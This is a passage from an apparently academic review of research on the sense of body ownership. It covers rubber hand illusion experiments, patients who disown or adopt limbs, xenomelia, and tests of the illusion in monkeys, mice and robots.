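Someone who thinks the feeling of ownership is more than broadcasting will say that broadcasting only explains why people can report ownership. The experiments cannot settle this, because Lanfranco and colleagues define awareness as experience plus the ability to report it, and measure it by reports. In terms of the seven features, they found a close link between binding and self-attribution. The link extends to felt mineness only if people's reports describe such a feeling.

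According to the theory, ignition is sudden, but choices and ratings both improved gradually with longer delays and more taps. This may only be because the measures average over many trials, which would hide a sudden change in any one trial.

### Where the hand is and whose it is

Proprioceptive drift seems to be promising evidence for unfelt ownership, because it can occur in people who report no feeling of ownership. In the first experiment by Rohde and colleagues, robots stroked the rubber hand and the real hand for seven minutes, stopping every ten seconds so that participants could judge whether a dot of light was to the left or right of their hidden finger. Drift was 6.5 cm in the ten people who received synchronous strokes and 3.9 cm in the ten who received mismatched strokes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But only the synchronous group tended to agree with the statements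 about the illusion.

In a second experiment with 30 people, drift depended on how often Rohde and colleagues interrupted the stroking. After two minutes of continuous stroking, drift was about 1 cm when the strokes were asynchronous and 5.9 cm when they were synchronous. When they stopped every ten seconds to measure it, drift was about 5 cm in both conditions. Drift was 6.5 cm after participants just looked at the rubber hand for two minutes.

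Rohde and colleagues infer that people's felt hand position drifts towards a visible hand by default, and that a long run of mismatched touches stops this drift by giving the brain evidence that the two hands are different. On this view, the usual comparison between synchronous and asynchronous strokes makes ownership and drift look more closely connected than they are. However, the second experiment provides weaker evidence about reported ownership, because the researchers relied on what participants said afterwards instead of giving them a questionnaire. Samad and colleagues found that many people report ownership after only looking at a rubber hand, so ownership may have accompanied some of the drift that occurred without touch.

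Abdulkarim and Ehrsson produced the opposite separation in two experiments, each with 18 people. They placed the participant's real hand on a motorized platform that moved 8 cm in 90 seconds, too slowly for people to notice. In one experiment, the platform carried the hand towards or away from the rubber hand during the stroking. Participants' pointing shifted with it, but their ratings of the illusion hardly changed. In the other, the illusion was about as strong when the hand moved away as when it stayed still. People reported owning the rubber hand even when they judged their real hand to be further from it.

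These groups were too small to rule out a modest effect on ownership. Abdulkarim and Ehrsson also measured the shift from where people had pointed before the stroking, without correcting for where the hand ended up, so the much larger effect of the platform could have hidden a slight pull towards the rubber hand. But they did show that ownership doesn't require the hand's felt position to shift towards the rubber hand overall.

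*Trust me, you are there* found that verbal instructions changed where people predicted their body would be, but not their feeling that a body was theirs. An illusion produced by matching sight and touch changed both. Ownership and drift in felt position are still related in some way, since Abdulkarim, Hayatou and Ehrsson (2021), in *Sustained rubber hand illusion after the end of visuotactile stimulation*, found that they fade over a similar period once the stroking stops.

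None of this is evidence of unfelt ownership. Drift is an error about where one's hand is, and a person can make it without treating the rubber hand as theirs. Drift is also at least partly felt, because participants indicate where their hand *seems* to be. These experiments show that relocation and self-attribution do not always occur together, so a functional specification has to list them separately. They would show that ownership itself can go unfelt only if relocation were enough for ownership, which few people would accept.

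### Strokes that nobody sees

Another approach is to make the causes of ownership invisible. Salomon, Noel and colleagues (2017), in *Unconscious integration of multisensory bodily inputs in the peripersonal space*, used continuous flash suppression, which presents an image to one eye and bright patterns that change about ten times a second to the other. The person sees the patterns but is unaware of the image.

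In the first of four experiments involving 98 people in total, participants pressed a button when they felt a vibration on the forehead as a virtual ball approached their face. They responded faster the closer the ball was, and equally so when suppression made the ball invisible. A ball moving away had no such effect. In the second experiment, the researchers made the touch so faint that people normally noticed it only 60 per cent of the time. An approaching ball helped them notice it, whether or not they could see the ball. The brain can evidently combine sight and touch near the body when the person is unaware of what they are seeing.

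The third experiment applied this to the full-body illusion. Participants saw a virtual body from behind while a robot stroked their backs, and a dot moved up and down the virtual back to represent the strokes. In some trials, suppression hid the dot but left the body visible. Participants rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they felt that the body was them. With a visible dot, the average was 4.8 when it matched the strokes and 3.5 when it did not. With an invisible dot, the averages were 3.2 and 2.8, a small difference but statistically reliable on a one-tailed test, which tests for an effect in only the expected direction.

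In a fourth experiment, the researchers measured the boundary of the space that the brain treats as close to the body by finding how near an approaching sound had to be before it sped up responses to touch. Matching but invisible strokes shifted this boundary towards the virtual body.

Salomon and colleagues checked whether participants could see the dot. They discarded trials in which participants noticed something (about 4 per cent in the third experiment and 12 per cent in the fourth), and in the remaining trials of the third experiment participants could only guess whether the dot had matched the strokes. Discarding trials is not a perfect safeguard, because people may fail to report a faint glimpse. But if the suppression worked, the result is difficult to explain by suggestion, because participants could not expect more from the matching strokes without knowing which strokes matched.

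The experiment shows that ownership can have an unconscious cause, but not that ownership itself can be unconscious, since the evidence for the change was people's reports of what they felt, and all the average ratings were low. This is compatible with Lanfranco and colleagues' conclusion, despite their suggestion that ownership differs from cases where unconscious signals in one sense affect conscious perception in another. An unseen stroke could influence whether the brain reaches the threshold for ownership, and people could still feel ownership whenever the brain reaches it.

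### A hand that comes back into view

The closest thing to evidence for unfelt ownership may come from binocular rivalry. When each eye is shown a different image, people usually see one image at a time, switching every second or two. In *Body ownership promotes visual awareness*, van der Hoort, Reingardt and Ehrsson (2017) showed a hand to one eye and changing blue patterns to the other. A ball on a stick moved across both images, so participants could always see it. The experimenter stroked the participant's real hand with an identical ball at the same moments. Participants held down a button whenever they saw the hand.

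In the first experiment, 30 people saw the hand 43.6 per cent of the time when they also felt the strokes, and 39.1 per cent when they only saw the ball moving. A second group of 30 showed a similar difference (39.9 against 35.6 per cent). But when the researchers turned the hand image upside down, feeling the strokes made almost no difference (36.5 against 36.4 per cent). Touch therefore seems to have helped participants see the hand only when its position allowed them to experience it as their own.

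Touch also had an effect while participants couldn't see the hand. In the pooled data from both experiments, a stroke raised the chance of the hand returning to view by nearly 6 percentage points when participants felt the stroke, but by only about 1 point when they did not. Van der Hoort and colleagues suggest that information about ownership survives in the brain's traces of the suppressed image. If so, the brain was treating the image as the person's own hand even though the person could not see it.

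In eLife's *Decision letter*, the reviewer Megan Peters offered a simpler explanation, that the brain may strengthen a visual signal that agrees with touch and limb position, without ownership having any effect on awareness. On this account, the upright hand with touch provided more matching information than the other conditions. The researchers had also measured ownership too rarely to separate its effect from that of the match, usually with one questionnaire at the end. People with a stronger illusion did show a larger effect in the first experiment (a correlation of 0.53), but in the second the correlation was only 0.24 and could be due to chance. In the published paper, the researchers accept that they cannot tell whether ownership acts on awareness directly or by strengthening early visual signals.

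Even if ownership does cause the effect, people may feel that ownership. The hand disappeared for only a couple of seconds at a time, and participants may have kept feeling that it was theirs while the blue patterns hid it, just as people feel that a hand is theirs when they put it in a pocket. Nobody asked them at those moments whether the hand still felt like theirs.

### What would decide the matter

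A better experiment would need a sign of ownership that doesn't require people to consult their feelings. Skin conductance is a poor sign because people can be alarmed by threats to things they don't own. Preparation to withdraw the threatened hand is more specific to ownership. Researchers could keep the two rubber hands but hide the visible strokes with flash suppression, then bring a needle towards one hand at random while measuring activity in the motor cortex. In other trials, they would ask participants which hand felt like their own and how clearly. In some trials, neither rubber hand should be stroked in time with the real one, and the participants should include people who never report the illusion.

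Suppose the motor cortex responded differently to the hand with matching strokes than to the other hand, while the same people's choices and ratings were at chance. Suppose also that this difference disappeared when the researchers rotated the hands or replaced them with blocks. The response would then show binding, boundary and protection together in people who reported no ownership, which would be good evidence that much of functional ownership can occur without being felt.

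A sceptic could still say that the participants had a feeling too faint to report, though this would be less plausible if they had to choose a hand on every trial and did no better than chance. Or the sceptic could say that the brain was only preparing to protect the hand and did not yet treat it as the person's own. This second objection is about which of the six features ownership requires, so more sensitive measurements would not answer it.

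If motor preparation and reported ownership appeared at the same delays and disappeared in the same conditions, the evidence linking processing to feeling would be much stronger than it is now. The result would still fit both the view that the feeling is the processing and the view that the feeling always accompanies the processing. No experiment of this kind could distinguish the two views, because both predict the same responses and reports.

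## What patients who disown or adopt limbs show

The rubber hand illusion usually changes several features of ownership at once, and only for a few minutes. Brain damage, nerve damage and some psychiatric conditions can change one feature for years without changing others. They can also make people deny that their own hand is theirs, which the illusion rarely does.

### Disowning an arm

Somatoparaphrenia is the delusion that one's own limb belongs to someone else. It usually follows damage to the right side of the brain and affects the left arm, which is often paralysed. De Vignemont quotes a patient who, when an examiner touched the hand, said somebody had left it there. The patient didn't find having a foreign hand odd, and added that their own hand was not like this one.

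De Vignemont (2010), in *Embodiment, ownership and disownership*, points out that an affected limb may seem unfamiliar, unreal, useless or not their own to patients. Their words don't always show which they mean. One patient's remark to an examiner, "Feel, it's warmer than mine", is about temperature as well as about whose hand it is.

Some of these patients can feel touches on the arm they disown, so numbness can't explain every case, although many do seem to have lost all feeling in the arm. *Have I Been Touched?* (2024) describes a study by Valentina Moro and colleagues that included the two patients whose accuracy de Vignemont cites against Martin. When the researchers moved the disowned hand to the right side of space, these two patients reported touches on it but still said it wasn't theirs. When the researchers moved the good hand to the left, the patients missed some touches on it.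 So part of their apparent numbness was neglect, a failure to notice things on one side of space that often follows damage to the opposite side of the brain.

In 2002, Gabriella Bottini and colleagues reported the case of a woman who attributed her left hand to her niece. She reported touches on that hand when the examiner said he would touch her niece's hand, but not when he said he would touch her left hand. She apparently felt touch in a hand that she took to be someone else's.

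Loss of limb position sense makes disownership more likely but does not explain it. In *Proprioception as a sensory root for body and motor awareness*, Salvato, Casile and colleagues (2025) tested 46 people a few days after a right-hemisphere stroke. While the patient's eyes were closed, the examiner placed the left arm in each of six positions, and the patient had to describe the position and copy it with the right arm. After adjustment for paralysis, the nine patients who disowned the left arm scored about 2.3 out of 6, and the others scored 4.0. Of the 23 patients with a paralysed left arm, 14 did not disown it. Salvato and colleagues also cite patients who disowned a limb despite intact proprioception.

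A failure to recognise that a hand could be one's own does not explain the delusion either. In *Welcoming back my arm*, Jenkinson, Papadaki and colleagues (2020) describe their group's earlier study of 31 patients with right-hemisphere damage. Almost all of them felt that a rubber hand was theirs within 15 seconds of looking at it, without any stroking. Some had somatoparaphrenia, and they accepted the rubber hand in the same place where they rejected their own.

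### Threats to a disowned hand

Romano, Gandola and colleagues (2014), in *Arousal responses to noxious stimuli in somatoparaphrenia and anosognosia*, found that patients with somatoparaphrenia showed the usual rise in skin conductance when a painful stimulus approached the good hand, but a weaker response when it approached the disowned one. Patients who had impaired awareness of sensation but still felt that the affected hand was theirs responded normally, so a loss of feeling is unlikely to explain the weak response. Neglect is harder to exclude, because someone who overlooks the left side of space may not notice a needle there. The comparison is fair only if both groups had a similar degree of neglect.

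Patients can still feel pain in a hand they disown. De Vignemont cites a patient who cried out when an examiner pinched the disowned hand, and says that such patients wince and pull away as other people do. If both findings hold in the same patients, somatoparaphrenia weakens their anticipation of harm to the hand but not their reaction when harm occurs.

### Where the damage is

Lesion studies link disownership to a network of brain areas more consistently than to any one area. According to Gandola and colleagues (2012), in *An anatomical account of somatoparaphrenia*, the three earlier group studies had each proposed a different set of areas. The areas are hard to isolate partly because a stroke large enough to cause disownership usually also causes neglect and paralysis, and many patients deny that they are paralysed. Gandola and colleagues therefore compared 11 patients who had somatoparaphrenia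 with 11 who didn't, matched for these other symptoms. They found damage across a network of frontal, temporal and parietal areas, and in structures deep in the brain.

*How the Mind Creates the Body and What Can Go Wrong* summarises a later study by Moro's group that compared 23 patients who disowned a limb with 26 who did not. Disownership was associated with damage to the supramarginal gyrus, in the parietal lobe, and with broken connections between frontal, insular and parietal areas. *Motor Versus Body Awareness*, by Moro, Pernigo and Tsakiris, reported deeper damage, mainly in the basal ganglia and the surrounding white matter.

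The deep damage also appears in patients who disown a paralysed arm but admit that it is paralysed. *What is Mine?* (Invernizzi, Gandola and colleagues, 2013) describes five of them. Their lesions mostly spared the areas that earlier work had linked to denial of paralysis, so disownership is not just a form of that denial. But all five had neglect, so even in these unusually pure cases, disowning an arm can't be separated from trouble attending to the side it is on.

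These results fit the imaging studies of healthy people, in which the feeling of owning a rubber hand involved parietal and premotor areas. If feeling that a hand is one's own requires the brain to combine signals from several areas, cutting the connections between them could be as disruptive as destroying one of them.

### Knowing and feeling

Doctors usually detect disownership by asking patients whose arm it is. In *Unveiling covert disownership after stroke*, Cataldo, Tipura and colleagues (2025) investigated whether this misses milder cases. They asked 105 patients, within 17 days of a stroke, to mark a point on a vertical line to show how far each of several body parts belonged to them, which they called "knowing". Later in the study they added a second line, "feeling", for how far the part felt like the patient's own. Healthy people almost always marked the top of both lines.

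Only four patients disowned a body part when the examiner asked whose it was. But 27 of the 105 gave abnormal answers about knowing that their body parts were their own, and 14 of the 69 who answered the question about feeling this gave abnormal answers. Some patients had damage on the left side of the brain and gave low ratings to the right side of the body. Researchers may have overlooked such cases before because left-sided damage often impairs speech.

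Nineteen of the patients who answered both questions had an abnormal rating on at least one, with nine abnormal on both, five only on knowing and five only on feeling. This suggests that self-attribution and felt mineness can each fail without the other failing. De Vignemont had listed the possibility that someone might feel that a limb is theirs but judge that it isn't, but had only one doubtful example.

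The suggestion is weak, though. Healthy people's answers varied so little that a slightly lower rating could count as abnormal, and a patient near the cut-off might have fallen on different sides of it for the two questions by chance. Spatial neglect is again a concern, because 20 of the 27 patients with abnormal knowing had it, compared with 29 of the other 78, although disownership was no more severe in patients with neglect.

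### Adopting someone else's arm

Some stroke patients make the opposite mistake and take another person's arm for their own. For *Pain and Body Awareness* (2013), Lorenzo Pia, Francesca Garbarini and their colleagues in Turin tested 17 patients with right-hemisphere damage. A second experimenter sat behind the patient and placed their own left arm on the table, between the patient's left arm and the middle of the patient's body. When asked to reach for their own left hand, 11 of the 17 patients nearly always reached for the experimenter's. They didn't make this mistake when only their own arms were on the table.

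Patients who adopt an arm do not need synchronous stroking to do so, but they are otherwise selective. They did not adopt a rubber glove or an arm that lay on the far side of their own or pointed towards them, and they never adopted a right arm. *Bimanual coupling paradigm as an effective tool to investigate productive behaviors* (Garbarini and Pia, 2013) reports that they look after the adopted arm as if it were theirs and that the delusion is stable.

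Pia and colleagues pricked each hand with a sharp tip, always with the same force, and asked for pain ratings from 0 to 5. The table gives the averages.

| Hand that the experimenter pricked | Patients who adopted the arm | Patients who did not | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own left | 2.64 | 2.58 | 4.05 |
| Other person's left | 2.64 | 0 | 0 |
| Own right | 3.64 | 4.42 | 4.15 |
| Other person's right | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |

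The adopters reported as much pain when the experimenter pricked the other person's left hand as when he pricked their own. Nothing touched their own left hand while he pricked the other person's.

These ratings may not describe pain. Seven of the 11 adopters had little feeling in the left hand but were unaware of the loss, so even the ratings for their own hand may partly reflect what they expected to feel. Two others knew that their left hand was numb and gave low ratings for both their own left hand and the adopted one. The ratings seem to follow what each patient believed their hand could feel. This is good evidence that the patients really believed the adopted arm was theirs, but weaker evidence that they felt anything in it.

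A reflex is harder to explain by expectation. An electric shock to the wrist makes people blink, and they blink more strongly when the hand is close to the face. In *Bodily ownership modulation in defensive responses* (2016), Fossataro, Gindri and colleagues used this reflex to test five adopters, one patient with similar impairments who did not adopt arms, and ten healthy people. In one condition, the participant's own hand was 4 cm from the face. In another, it stayed about 60 cm away and someone else's hand was near the face.

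In healthy people, their own hand near the face strengthened the blink much more than another person's hand did. The same was true of patients who adopted other people's arms, but only on their unaffected side. On the affected side, a stranger's hand strengthened the blink as much as their own. A man with similar impairments who did not adopt arms responded like the healthy group. Since the brainstem produces this reflex, ownership seems to influence even very basic defences. However, the groups were tiny, and he was the only comparison patient with similar impairments.

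Adoption also extends to movement. The patients usually know that their left arm is paralysed. But when the other person moves the adopted arm, they say they moved their own, according to *From embodying tool to embodying alien limb*. Garbarini and colleagues showed in 2013 that this also affects the good hand. When healthy people draw lines with one hand and circles with the other, the lines bend into ovals because the two movements interfere. These patients' lines bent in the same way when the experimenter's hand drew the circles. Their brains apparently treated the adopted arm as one the patients were moving.

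Ronga, Garbarini and colleagues (2019) note in *‘See Me, Feel Me’* that neglect often accompanies adoption. But neglect does not seem to be necessary for adoption, since five of Pia and colleagues' 11 adopters did not have it by the usual cut-off on a standard test.

### Wanting a limb removed

The symptoms of stroke patients are difficult to interpret because these patients have so many impairments at once. People with xenomelia, also called body integrity identity disorder, do not present this difficulty. They want a doctor to amputate a healthy limb, often because it has never felt like part of them. Van Dijk, van Wingen and colleagues (2013), in *Neural Basis of Limb Ownership in Individuals with Body Integrity Identity Disorder*, emphasise that people with the condition have no apparent brain damage. They can feel and move the limb, and they know that it is theirs.

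Van Dijk and colleagues scanned people with xenomelia while touching the unwanted leg and the accepted one. Touch on the unwanted leg produced less activity than touch on the accepted leg in the ventral premotor cortex, an area that studies of the rubber hand illusion have linked to ownership. Touch on either leg produced a stronger response in other touch-related areas than in a comparison group.

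Romano, Sedda and Bottini (2015), in *Body ownership*, tested the response to threat in ten people with the condition. Their skin conductance rose less for the unwanted limb than for the accepted one when a painful stimulus approached without making contact, but rose more when the stimulus touched the limb. The first result matches what Romano and colleagues had found in somatoparaphrenia, and here neither a delusion nor neglect can explain it. A simpler explanation is that people who want to lose a leg worry less about harm to it, though their stronger response to contact would then be surprising.

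### Numb limbs and missing limbs

De Vignemont's 2010 paper lists the loss of touch and proprioception among the conditions in which people feel that a limb is alien while believing that it is theirs. Ian Waterman, who lost both senses, felt this way at first, but his sense of ownership later returned. His case suggests that ownership doesn't depend on a steady supply of touch and proprioception. It doesn't show that ownership can survive without any sensation, because he could still feel pain and temperature.

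De Vignemont cites a study in which only 5 of 36 people denied that a limb numbed by local anaesthetic was theirs. The numbness was brief, and the others could remember how the limb normally felt and expect the feeling to return. Still, most people evidently keep their sense of owning a limb for a while after they lose feeling in it.

Amputees can feel ownership of a limb that isn't there. Most continue to feel the missing limb, often with pain. In 1996, V. S. Ramachandran and Diane Rogers-Ramachandran asked ten amputees to put their remaining hand on one side of an upright mirror, so that its reflection appeared where they felt the phantom to be. When they moved the real hand, six of them felt the phantom move too. One had felt no movement in his phantom for ten years. The experiment shows that the brain still combines vision with the felt position of a limb that sends it no signals.

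Some people who have all their limbs feel an extra one. De Vignemont takes this as evidence that a person can feel that an extra hand is theirs without disowning any of their others.

Evidence about prostheses is less systematic. De Vignemont quotes an amputee who could feel some things touching the prosthesis without looking, and cites a study in which prosthesis users overestimated the length of their stump. But many studies measure only how satisfied people are with the device or how often they wear it, and a prosthesis can be useful and comfortable without feeling like part of the wearer's body.

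### A whole body that feels unreal

People with depersonalization feel estranged from their whole body without believing that it belongs to someone else. De Vignemont describes some who touch themselves repeatedly, or pour hot water over their skin, to reassure themselves that their bodies exist.

There is some evidence that people with depersonalization have weaker emotional responses. Mauricio Sierra and colleagues (2002) showed unpleasant pictures to 15 people with chronic depersonalization and 15 healthy people. Skin conductance rose less in the group with depersonalization. This would fit Bradley's idea that ownership disorders can involve a loss of concern for the body. But the pictures did not threaten the participants' own bodies, so the result could reflect a general dulling of emotion.

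### What comes apart

The table compares these conditions on the seven features. For adopted arms, phantoms and prostheses, "kept" means the person treats the limb as they would one of their own. Entries marked "by report" rest only on what people say.

| Condition | Binding | Boundary | Relocation | Control | Protection | Self-attribution | Felt mineness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somatoparaphrenia | Unknown | Kept | Kept in some | Usually lost | Partly lost | Lost | Unknown |
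| Adoption of another's arm | Unknown | Kept | Kept, by report | Kept | Kept | Kept | Unknown |
| Xenomelia | Unknown | Unknown | Kept | Kept | Partly lost | Kept | Lost, by report |
| Loss of touch and proprioception | Lost | Unknown | Lost | Kept, using sight | Unknown | Kept | Lost, then regained, by report |
| Phantom limb | Kept in some | Unknown | Kept | Kept in some | Unknown | Kept | Unknown |
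| Prosthesis | Unknown | Kept in some | Kept in some | Kept | Unknown | Kept in some | Unknown |
| Depersonalization | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Kept | Unknown | Kept | Lost, by report |

Some of these entries are judgment calls. "Relocation" here covers whether people feel touch and position in the limb. "Boundary" is marked as kept in somatoparaphrenia because patients accept a rubber hand, so they can still sort objects by shape and position. Someone who counts excluding one's own arm as a sorting failure would mark it as lost.

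Neither control of a limb nor a sense of owning it guarantees the other. People with xenomelia move the unwanted leg normally, and most of the paralysed patients in Salvato and colleagues' study still felt that the paralysed arm was theirs. These findings add to the case against the view that people own whatever they can move directly. Xenomelia is harder for that view to explain, because the person can use the leg.

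### Whether feeling a limb is enough to own it

On Martin's account, people own a limb simply by feeling sensations in it, so no one should be able to disown a limb in which they still feel sensations. Some patients with somatoparaphrenia seem to do this. Defenders of the account can reply in two ways, each more convincing for some conditions than for others.

The patients may still experience the arm as their own and only judge otherwise. This is hard to rule out because they are delusional, and people who insist that a niece's hand is attached to their shoulder may not report their own experience reliably. Many also have poor general cognition. Most patients in Jenkinson and colleagues' study scored well below the normal range on a standard test, and their memory scores varied widely. A patient with a poor memory may be unable to compare how the arm feels now with how it felt before the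 stroke. These problems do not apply to xenomelia, in which people have sensation in the limb and know that it is theirs, but say that it does not feel like theirs. Xenomelia is therefore a better counterexample to Martin than somatoparaphrenia is, although philosophers have discussed it less.

According to de Vignemont, Bermúdez gives the other reply. He accepts that patients experience the limb as alien, but thinks this is because their sensations are abnormal, not because they lack a feeling of ownership. De Vignemont answers that patients report no difference in touch between the two hands, but those reports cover only what they notice about touch. The remark about the warmer hand suggests that other sensations can differ.

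Jenkinson and colleagues tested a version of this reply. They suggest that the arm feels numb, cold or otherwise wrong, and that patients conclude it can't be theirs because their own arm would not feel like that. This would explain why the same patients accept a rubber hand, which produces no strange sensations of its own. If so, pleasant sensations might strengthen the sense of ownership. The researchers stroked the forearms of 26 patients at 3 cm per second, a speed that strongly activates nerve fibres associated with pleasant touch, or at 18 cm per second, which does not. In other trials the patients did the stroking themselves. Ownership of the arm rose significantly after the experimenter stroked it slowly.

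Slow touch is encouraging as a treatment, but the result supports the hypothesis only indirectly. Jenkinson and colleagues didn't measure the strange sensations that slow touch was supposed to reduce, because they are hard to measure reliably at the bedside. In addition, six of the 26 patients showed no disownership at the start. Attention from another person could account for part of the benefit, though it would not explain why the speed of touch mattered.

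The reply about abnormal sensations applies to xenomelia too. People with the condition respond more strongly to contact with the unwanted limb, and their brains respond unusually to touch in general. So Martin can say that no one has yet found a limb with entirely normal sensation that its owner experiences as foreign. But this reply implies that feeling sensations in a limb is not enough for ownership, because they may be the wrong kind. Martin would then have to say which sensations count, and his account was attractive partly because it didn't require such a distinction.

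### Noticing that something is missing

De Vignemont argued in her 2010 paper that disowning a limb involves more than lacking the feeling that it is one's own. If so, these conditions tell us less about ordinary ownership than they otherwise would. On what she calls the discovery theory, people assume by default that their usual body is theirs. They begin to feel that a limb is alien only when they detect a conflict, for example because the left hand feels different from the right. Someone could therefore lack the feeling of ownership for a limb and not notice.

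The theory explains why most people don't disown a limb under anaesthetic, since they know why it feels different. It also fits the finding that abnormal ratings after a stroke were much more common than open denials. But if people can lose the feeling of ownership without noticing, that feeling is very hard to study. The theory also weakens the argument from contrast, because a patient's sense of strangeness would come from detecting a conflict, which could happen even if there had never been a feeling of ownership to lose.

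Protection may be a better guide, because it doesn't depend on people noticing anything. The response to an approaching threat is weaker for limbs that people disown and stronger for arms that they adopt, as the protective view predicts. People with xenomelia judge that the affected limb is theirs, as healthy people do, but their response to a threat approaching it is reduced, as in somatoparaphrenia. The response therefore seems to match how the limb feels to them rather than what they believe about it.

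If that is right, the loss of felt mineness in xenomelia has an effect that researchers can measure without asking about ownership, and a functional specification could include that effect. The evidence comes from ten people who wanted to be rid of the limb, so it needs a comparison with people who feel estranged from their bodies but want to keep them. People with depersonalization would provide that comparison if researchers measured their responses to threats against their own hands instead of their responses to unpleasant pictures.

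## The illusion in animals and robots

Animals and robots can't rate statements from −3 to +3, so researchers must rely on their behaviour. This has one advantage over questionnaires, because a mouse is very unlikely to guess what the experimenter hopes to find. But each test measures only some of the seven features, and none measures felt mineness.

| Test | Sign of the illusion | Features it can reach |
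|---|---|---|
| The animal points at a target with an arm it cannot see | Its aim is off by an amount that depends on a seen arm | Binding, relocation, control |
| The animal reaches for its own hidden hand | The reach bends towards a fake hand | Relocation, control, perhaps a wordless kind of self-attribution |
| Something threatens or pinches a fake limb | The animal looks, pulls back or flees | Protection |
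| Electrodes record from neurons | Activity varies with how well the seen and felt arms match | Binding |

To test the limits of the illusion, researchers repeat an experiment with a block in place of the fake limb, or with the fake limb in a posture that doesn't match the real limb's, and check whether the effect disappears.

### Monkeys pointing at a target

Around 2000, Michael Graziano and colleagues found neurons in the premotor and parietal cortex of monkeys that responded to the seen position of a fake arm as well as the felt position of the real one. This showed binding in single cells but did not show any effect on behaviour. Errante, Rossi Sebastiano and colleagues (2024) quote Graziano's caution in *Shared body representation constraints in human and non-human primates behavior*: "We did not know if the false arm 'fooled' the monkey".

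In 2019, Wen Fang, Liping Wang and colleagues at the Institute of Neuroscience, Chinese Academy of Sciences, published an experiment on monkeys and people, which the institute describes in *Representation of Bodily Self-Consciousness in the Macaque Brain* (2019). The subjects reached for targets with a hidden arm while a video system showed them an arm in a different position. If the seen arm points 10 degrees to the right of the real one, a monkey that relies on sight will line up the seen arm with the target, so its real arm will end up 10 degrees to the left of the target. A monkey that relies on proprioception will make no error, because it will line up its real arm. The size of the error therefore shows how much the seen arm has shifted the monkey's estimate of where its own arm is.

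Zhao, Lu and Zeng (2023), who later gave a robot a similar task, report in *Brain-inspired bodily self-perception model for robot rubber hand illusion* that the monkeys' reaching error grew at first with the angle between the arms, then levelled off or even shrank once the angle passed 20 degrees. A brain that always combined the two signals would make ever larger errors as the arms moved apart. The causal inference model predicts the levelling off, because a wide gap makes it less likely that the two arms are the same arm. Fang and colleagues compared the two models and found that causal inference fitted the monkeys' reaches well.

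The human participants also reported how much the seen arm felt like their own. The researchers used each person's reaches to estimate the probability that the brain had assigned to a common source. People with a higher estimated probability reported more ownership.

Fang and colleagues then recorded from the premotor cortex of two monkeys. Some neurons fired more when the seen and felt arms agreed than when the monkey had only proprioception, and these fired less as the gap between the arms widened. Others fired more with proprioception alone, and their firing increased as the gap widened. The researchers could decode the probability of a common source from the activity of the whole population. When they replaced the seen arm with a piece of wood, the errors shrank and the neural activity corresponded to a lower probability. The experiment therefore covered boundary as well as binding and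 relocation.

Whether it reached ownership is less certain. *Uncertainty-based inference of a common cause for body ownership* objects that a reaching error is an indirect sign of ownership, because the error could come from locating the arm in order to move it. The human reports partly answer this objection, but they link reaching to ownership in people, and we have to assume that the same link exists in monkeys.

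The location of the recordings is also puzzling, because brain scans of people found activity that followed this probability in parietal but not premotor cortex. *Neural dynamics of causal inference in the macaque frontoparietal circuit*, a later study of three monkeys doing reaching tasks, covered 412 premotor and 238 parietal neurons and reports differences between the two areas. However, one of the paper's reviewers pointed out that apparently only one of the monkeys had contributed recordings from both areas, so the differences could partly be due to variation between the animals.

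### A monkey reaching for its own hand

Errante and colleagues adapted the reaching test used with stroke patients who take another person's arm for their own. A monkey can learn this test without verbal instructions. The researchers trained one rhesus monkey to touch its left hand with its right when a red light came on. The left hand was out of sight, and beside it lay a fake monkey arm made of fibreglass and covered in synthetic leather.

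The experimenter stroked the monkey's real left hand and a fake left hand for two minutes, and again for 10 to 12 seconds before each reach. The two hands were stroked either in time with each other or out of time, and the fake hand lay either in line with the monkey's shoulder or further out. Over 480 reaches, the path of the right hand bent towards the fake hand only when the strokes were in time and the fake hand was in line with the shoulder. Twenty people doing a version of the task showed the same pattern.

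This is close to a good test of self-attribution, since the monkey's task is to find its *own* hand. But its earlier training weakens that interpretation. Before teaching the monkey to respond to the light, the researchers had taught it to reach for whichever part of its left forearm they touched. If synchronous stroking makes the touch seem to come from the fake hand, the monkey might reach towards that hand because it feels the touch there, whether or not it feels that the hand is its own. Errante and colleagues also tested only one monkey, a limitation they acknowledge in asking for a replication.

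### Mice and a false paw

Earlier work on mice used the tail. Experimenters stroked a rubber tail and the real one at the same time, then grasped the rubber tail and scored by eye how the mouse moved its head. *Rubber tail illusion is weakened in Ca2+-dependent activator protein for secretion 2* found a weaker effect in mice lacking the gene for that protein. Mice are useful partly because researchers can remove a gene and test whether the illusion changes. But the tail has drawbacks for studying the illusion, because mice rarely see their tails and people have no equivalent body part to compare.

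*Embodiment of an artificial limb in mice* moved the test to the forelimb and automated it. The researchers fixed the heads of ten mice and held each mouse's right forelimb out of sight under a platform. A painted 3D-printed copy lay on the platform, less than 1.5 cm from the real limb. Motorized brushes stroked the limb and the copy for two minutes, either together or at unrelated moments. Then a motor swung a white plastic arrowhead towards the copy at 0.8 metres per second and stopped it less than 1 cm away. Each mouse went through both conditions daily for five days, while cameras tracked its eyes.

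In both conditions the mice looked quickly towards the threatened paw. About a second later, they looked towards it again and kept looking for several seconds if the strokes had been synchronous, but their eyes returned to where they had been if the strokes had been asynchronous. They hardly reacted when the arrowhead appeared without any stroking beforehand.

Forty days later, the researchers repeated the experiment on nine of the mice with a white block instead of the paw. Synchrony still had an effect, but a smaller and briefer one. The researchers take this as a sign that mice, like people, accept a limb more readily than an arbitrary object. Since the block always came second, the mice could also have become used to the arrowhead. The researchers think this might have weakened the response to the block, but not the difference between the responses to synchronous and asynchronous strokes.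 That conclusion seems hasty, because a weaker response leaves less room for a difference.

It's also unclear that the mice were protecting anything. The paw was cuffed, so they could not pull it away, and they might have looked at the fast-moving object out of curiosity. Pupils widen with arousal, so the researchers expected wider pupils after synchronous strokes, but they found wider pupils after asynchronous strokes. The researchers suggest that mice looking at the bright white arrowhead took in more light, which would have narrowed their pupils. This may be right, but it leaves gaze as the main evidence, and gaze is better evidence that the mice were paying attention than that they were alarmed.

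The mice matter more for the dispute about suggestion. The researchers argue that expectations are unlikely to explain the result in an animal that doesn't know what the experiment is for. If so, the timing of touches can change the response to a threatened limb without demand characteristics. Lush and his colleagues could accept this and still hold that suggestion explains much of what people report, because mice can't report what they experience.

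### Octopuses

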